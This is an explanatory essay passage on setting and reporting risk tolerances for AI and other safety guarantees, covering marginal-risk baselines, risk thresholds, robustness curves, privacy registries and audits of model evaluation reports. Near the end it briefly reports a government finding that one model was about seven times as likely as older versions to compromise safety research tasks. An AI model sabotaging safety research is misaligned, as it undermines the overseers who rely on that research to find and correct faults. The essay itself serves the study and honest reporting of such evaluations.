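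In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini list the honest options when no one can demonstrate that a system meets its requirement. The operator can deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or not deploy it. Society can also openly set a weaker requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk. Feasibility is a proper consideration under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), where the cost of reducing a risk counts only once the risk is below an absolute limit.

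### No worse than what already exists

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not be riskier than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this principle with the growing use in AI of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline.

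The argument from marginal risk is that a release should be judged only by the harm it adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model with downloadable weights adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

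The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 1% before AI and 2% with a company's previous model, and the new model raises it to 2.2%. That adds 1.2 percentage points compared with the world before AI, but only 0.2 points compared with the previous model. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, the new model may add nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use all of these baselines, and some compare their models with human performance instead.

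A baseline that moves with each release can make rising risk look normal. If each model may be up to 10% riskier than the last, then after twenty more releases a model can be 6.7 times as risky as the first, even though every release met the tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, crediting Jide Alaga and Michael Chen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing models with existing ones could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. It adds that developers cannot withdraw downloadable models, so a release that later proves too dangerous stays in the baseline.

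Koessler and colleagues still prefer marginal risk for harms that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, and they want the added risk expressed in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they recognise that each company could excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its competitors'.

Marginal risk helps decide how much one release matters, but it cannot show that total risk is acceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the world before a stated date, prevents gradual drift. A separate limit on total risk is still necessary, because a hundred models can do more harm together than one, even if each is no worse than the last.

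### Using the same number as everyone else

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, acceptable probabilities range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. The two ends of that range can't both be right for the same kind of accident with the same benefits.

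A shared number makes results comparable, as 8/255 does on a leaderboard. A number can also deserve trust because of its history. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation because aviation has good data and an excellent safety record. That record justifies the ratio only where the new use has comparable harms and benefits.

The customary 95% confidence level is a convention. It allows up to one limit in twenty to be false, which may be too many when the failure is severe, and a stricter level requires relatively few extra tests.

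### Risk thresholds for AI

The argument from acceptable harm requires someone to say how much harm is acceptable, and AI developers have mostly avoided doing so. Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could limit how many percentage points a model adds to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

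They recommend using these limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose the acceptable risk, trace how a model could cause that harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Testers can then measure the model's ability, which is easier to estimate than the risk.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each step on the path to harm, so that none of them controls the final number.

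In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks, which consist of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% of traditional phishing messages.

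A network with two variables shows how the method works. If AI writes 40% of phishing messages, the overall click rate is

0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 12% ≈ 29%.

If new evidence raises AI's share to 70%, the estimate rises to 41%. The network also works backwards, from a click to the message's likely source. If AI's share is 40%, a message that someone clicked on has a 75% chance of having come from AI. A realistic network would add variables such as the number of attacks and the quality of spam filters, and experts would estimate the probabilities that lack data.

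The method makes assumptions visible and easy to update, but it can't make poor data reliable. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand. They describe how to build a network but don't propose a definitive threshold, and they say that deciding what is intolerable is a societal problem rather than a statistical one.

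The European Commission's code, which is voluntary, turns part of this into a procedure. For each major risk, a company that signs the code must:

- define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached
- justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable
- add a safety margin for later gains in ability, tests that underestimated the model, and safeguards that attackers get around
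- proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable with that margin.

The company must also tell the EU's AI Office how large the margins are and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold.

The margin makes the verdict stricter, which partly offsets a lenient tolerance. The code lists the accuracy of earlier assessments as one thing to consider, and a developer can use that accuracy to set the size of the margin. If its forecasts are usually within a factor of five of the real rates, as OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were, it could require a forecast to be below a fifth of the limit, though even this margin would not have covered OpenAI's worst error.

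But the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. It also lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate", so two companies can follow the same procedure and accept very different amounts of harm.

### Testing a chosen tolerance

Readers can check a guarantee's tolerance without redoing the analysis. The easiest check is whether the tolerance was set before the results came in, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight. A later change can be an honest correction, as with some of Anthropic's revised thresholds, but it needs a reason that would have been convincing before anyone knew the results.

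It also helps to halve the tolerance and see whether the verdict survives. A system with no failures in 3,000 tests meets a limit of 0.1% but not one of 0.05%. A system with 10 failures in 100,000 tests has an upper limit of 0.017%, so it meets both. For the first system, the choice of number decides the verdict, and the developer has to explain why it should be 0.1% rather than 0.05%. For the second, that argument can wait. (A smaller radius makes a robustness certificate weaker, so there the reader should double the tolerance instead.)

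Next, the reader should ask who bears the failures that the tolerance allows. Automatic brakes are convenient for the driver, but a pedestrian may be hit when they fail. An average failure rate can also hide a group that bears most of the failures, such as users whose language a safety filter does not cover. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places like schools and hospitals. An AI developer could likewise set a lower p for groups that failures would hurt more.

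Finally, the people who bear the failures should have had a say in the tolerance. Jackson and colleagues describe most AI cyber risks as involuntary, because the people affected are separate from the companies and governments that control the risks, and public opinion takes time to change safety standards. Nobody can ask every possible victim, but regulators can consult the public and be accountable to it, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. On this point, the EU code only requires a company to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, and the company can comply by answering that they don't.

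## How to report a guarantee with its tolerance

Readers can judge a guarantee only if the report gives every part of it. The strict form is "for all x in D and all z in S(x), z has property P", so the developer has to name the property P, the running system behind S and the inputs D. If there is a tolerance, the developer also has to give its value and unit, the reason for that value, and its direction (lenient or strict). If the evidence comes from a sample, readers need the confidence too. They also need to know how many cases the checker could not decide and which later changes end the guarantee.

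Leaving out any of these items invites a particular misreading, shown here for the braking system.

| Item to state | Example | Misreading if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Property | the label stays "vehicle" | The car stops in time. |
| System version and arithmetic | network 3.2, exact arithmetic | The proof covers the network in the car, which rounds. |
| Inputs or distribution | dry track, daylight | The result also holds on wet roads. |
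| Tolerance, unit and reason | up to 1 cm of contact, which the bumper absorbs | The car never touches anything. |
| Lenient or strict | lenient: a car that touches can pass | "± 1 cm" means the car has a centimetre to spare. |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided | The limit is certain. |
| Share left undecided | 30 of 500 images | The checker settled every case. |
| When the guarantee lapses | after any change to weights, camera or brakes | The next software update is covered too. |

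The reason for choosing a particular tolerance is easy to leave out because the number looks complete without it. Readers may then assume that the number was chosen by working out how much change is harmless.

Developers replace AI models so often that a guarantee can lapse within months. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends stating the exact model, how the researchers accessed it, its configuration and the dates of the experiments. It notes that a consumer label such as "ChatGPT" does not identify a model well enough to reproduce a result. The paper offers no validated timetable for when results expire. A developer usually can't give an expiry date either, but can list the changes that would make the evidence out of date.

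### Three headline claims written out

Suppose a carmaker advertises its braking system as "certified robust", "formally verified stable" and "passed the safety evaluation". With invented numbers, the full version of "certified robust" might read:

> A verifier proved that network 3.2 correctly labels 410 of 500 recorded daytime images as "vehicle" and keeps that label when no pixel value changes by more than 2/255. It found counterexamples for 45 images and ran out of time on 30. The network mislabelled the other 15 even without changes. We chose 2/255 because the verifier could not handle larger changes. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the car's network rounds, so they may not hold for it. They no longer apply if the weights or the image processing change.

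The claim covers 82% of a fixed set of images rather than all images, or at most 88% if every unfinished case is robust. The certificates cover practically none of the pictures that the car will take on the road. If the camera's noise has a standard deviation of two brightness steps, as in the earlier example, almost every new picture of the same scene differs from the recorded one by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel.

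"Formally verified stable" suggests that the controller always brings the car to rest at its planned stopping point, 50 cm in front of the obstacle. The full version might be:

> In a model of the car on a dry road, every approach that starts at most 40 m from the planned stopping point, at no more than 15 m/s, comes within 60 cm of that point at less than 0.6 m/s. We left out the states closer to the stopping point because the solver could not prove the condition there. The solver's slack, δ = 0.001, could have caused a false alarm but not a false proof. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and controller version 3.2. The guarantee no longer applies if the load or the tyres take the car's braking outside the model.

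The obstacle is inside the zone that the proof leaves out, so the car could creep forward and touch it at 0.5 m/s without contradicting anything the carmaker proved. The proof also doesn't show that the car ever stops.

For "passed the safety evaluation", the carmaker would have to write something like this:

> We drew 306 test stops at random from dry, daylight approaches at 30 to 60 km/h. Version 3.2 touched the obstacle in two of them. In six others, the clearance was too small for our gauge to show whether the car had touched it. Before testing, we set the pass mark at contact in no more than 1% of stops, the level that our previous model achieved. With 95% confidence, the contact rate on such approaches is at most 2.0% if the car touched the obstacle in none of the six unclear stops, and at most 4.7% if it did in all six. The result applies only until the software or brakes change.

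A pass mark of 1% allows three contacts in 306 stops, so the car fails if more than one of the six unclear stops was a contact. Even if the unclear stops are read favourably, the tests are consistent with a contact rate twice the pass mark. The mark is also lenient because it accepts some collisions, and the only reason given for it is a comparison with a baseline.

### Robustness curves

A certificate at a single radius can make the worse of two networks look better. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the choice of radius and norm "somewhat arbitrary" and propose showing the result at every radius. For each radius r, their robustness curve shows the share of inputs for which the classifier gives a wrong label somewhere within distance r. This share is the ordinary error rate at r = 0 and never decreases as r grows.

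The table shows points on the curves of two invented networks for the braking system, in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% |
| 1/255 | 12% | 15% |
| 2/255 | 27% | 21% |
| 4/255 | 61% | 34% |
| 8/255 | 96% | 58% |

Network A is better on unaltered images and at 1/255, and network B is better from 2/255 on. A carmaker that sells network A could report only the result at 1/255, one that sells network B could report only the result at 4/255, and both reports would be true. If carmakers report the whole curve, a buyer can look up the result at the radius that suits the camera.

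For a large network, nobody can calculate the curve exactly, but a developer can find upper and lower bounds for it. If an attack causes wrong labels on 20% of images at some radius, the curve is at least 20% there. If a verifier certifies 70% of images as correct and robust at the same radius, the curve is at most 30%. The remaining 10% of images are undecided, and plotting both bounds shows this share.

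A curve still depends on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. For other classifiers, it can change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, all the points lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a curved boundary, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 100% at that distance, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps.

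Robustness in the ℓ∞ norm implies robustness in the other two norms only at the same numerical radius, which makes the implied guarantee weak in practice. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03, far below the 0.14 to 0.5 that researchers usually test.

### Several tolerances, borderline cases and exact bounds

Results at several tolerances can show how large a system's safety margin is. Suppose a solver checks whether the braking car's clearance can fall below zero. It returns "δ-sat" with δ = 1 cm and "unsat" with δ = 1 mm. Together, the two answers show that the smallest clearance is between zero and 1 cm.

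For a statistical guarantee, the simplest way to cover many tolerances is to publish the numbers of tests and failures. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, a reader can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.10% at 95% confidence, 0.15% at 99% or 0.23% at 99.9%.

Developers can treat pass marks in the same way. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, in which developers set pass marks before they see the results, so that nobody can choose marks to fit them. The paper's own trial set no pass marks in advance, and its card records this as a finding and does not approve a release. The paper also reports that with a plausible pass mark of 0.80 on every measure, the system would have failed on two.

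A report should put cases close to the limit in their own class, as the verification competition has done with near misses since 2026. In the braking test, a carmaker would report 0.7% contacts if it counted the six unclear stops as non-contacts, and 2.6% if it counted them as contacts. If it also reports the number of unclear stops, readers can calculate both figures.

A report should state the exact upper limit on the failure rate instead of "no failures observed", because that phrase could describe ten tests or ten thousand. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on software that restores degraded industrial images, lists how many images a study needs for a given limit. An upper limit of 5% at 95% confidence requires 59 images with no failures, 93 with one failure and 153 with three.

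*SafeRestore* applies this rule to its own results. For one type of error, its tests included only 10 to 13 relevant images. An upper limit of 15% on the error rate would have required at least 19 images, even with no errors, and 13 images without an error would have given an upper limit of 21%. The paper therefore presents that result as a description of the sample, not as a certificate.

### The epsilon registry

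One of the first detailed proposals for publishing a tolerance along with the reasons for it came from privacy research. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to the statistics calculated from it. The tolerance is a parameter, ε, that controls how much one person's data can affect the result. Adding or removing that person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5, so a large ε can leave very little privacy.

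For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who had built differentially private systems and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry in which organisations would disclose ε and six other things, including the reasons for their choices.

The other entries are necessary because ε alone can mislead. A film recommendation service might promise ε = 0.1 for each film a customer watches, which sounds strict. But after 100 films, the privacy loss for the customer's whole history can add up to ε = 10, which allows output probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. The registry would therefore record what unit ε protects, how fast the losses accumulate and when the organisation stops using the data.

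Dwork and colleagues did not expect companies to disclose this voluntarily. They suggested several reasons, including that a specific public statement creates legal liability if the system works differently. They recommended a law requiring disclosure.

A registry opened in September 2025. OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, hosts it and names the 2019 proposal as its inspiration. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, including Kohli and Mulligan, propose that NIST, the US standards institute, run such a registry.

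*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype registry with entries for 21 real systems. A separate survey had found at least 42 such systems in papers and blog posts. The researchers wrote the entries themselves from public documents, so the entries are not evidence that companies are willing to contribute. The 16 practitioners they consulted liked the registry but worried about the work involved and the risk of making their choices public.

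To make joining easier, Nanayakkara and colleagues propose three levels of detail. The lowest requires only basic facts, such as the organisation's name and the purpose of the data, and ε is required only from the second level up. This may attract more entries, but a first-level entry would omit the number that organisations were meant to disclose under the original proposal.

### STREAM and the reports it measured

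The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers are supposed to state the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items, and a confidence interval with its confidence level.

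STREAM also covers pass marks. For full credit, a developer must say which scores would indicate that the dangerous capability is present or absent, explain why, and disclose whether it chose those scores before or after the test. Another criterion covers which results would have led to a different conclusion. The standard measures only reporting quality, so a clear account of a bad test can score well.

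Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they could apply, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by one or more. No report met the other seven, which included the criterion about results that would have changed the conclusion.

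Individual tests scored lower than this combined figure. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. All three researchers had helped write the standard. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so the figures show a starting point rather than a refusal to comply.

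OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader of that report alone would have seen no progress in a dangerous skill. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, which the report omitted, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

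### What the 2026 audits found

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the results left out at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.

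The median benchmark also had only 10.7% of the background details that the audit looked for, and none had a link to a preregistered plan. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

The audit gathered its data mainly from public databases and leaderboards, so it may count a detail as missing when a company has published it only in a long report. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern. But a reader who compares models on a leaderboard is missing the same details.

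Official guidance has not settled how to set pass marks. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what the test excludes and document every change to the procedure. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, including what score is good enough.

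System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, can also contain results that outsiders cannot reproduce. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that this was true of several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card did include a British government finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but put it under a reassuring headline. Simula found similar limitations in the cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with giving more information than either on some points.

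### The costs of full disclosure

Some details of a safety test can help people do harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer withhold these details from the public and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the published document that it has seen them. Readers have to trust that body, but they know that something is missing and who has checked it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), recommends a similar approach, with maximum transparency as the default.

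Tolerances are usually among the safer details to publish. An attacker learns very little from a failure limit of 1%, but could learn a great deal from the 45 images on which the verifier found counterexamples, so the carmaker should publish the number of images and keep the images themselves private. A radius is more sensitive than a failure limit but less sensitive than the images, because an attacker can learn from it how large a change the certificates do not cover. That is a reason to choose an adequate radius rather than hide an inadequate one, since an attacker can also find the weakness by trial and error.

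The more serious misuse of a published threshold is by the developer, who can tune a system until it just passes, as Volkswagen did when it manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Withholding the threshold from the public would not prevent this, because the company would still know it, and outsiders could no longer notice a suspiciously narrow pass. A better defence is to have someone outside the company run the test with secret items.

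Honest reporting can also put a company at a disadvantage. "Contact rate at most 2.0% with 95% confidence" looks worse than a competitor's "no failures observed", even if the competitor ran only ten tests. This supports Dwork and colleagues' case for a legal duty to disclose, since a company loses less by reporting its limits when every competitor has to do the same.

A report should also take account of the reader's limited time. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and even a blogger who reads such documents for each major release admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* to skipping parts. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they have little time for technical details. The *Evaluation Cards* website therefore opens with a plain-language summary, and researchers can switch to a detailed view of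 the same record.

A summary is safe only if it includes the tolerance. The system card that Simula criticised put the bad news where a hurried reader would miss it. The important facts about the braking test fit into one line: "2 to 8 contacts in 306 dry daytime stops; pass mark 3." That takes little more space than "passed the safety evaluation", and it shows that the verdict depends on six stops that nobody could classify.
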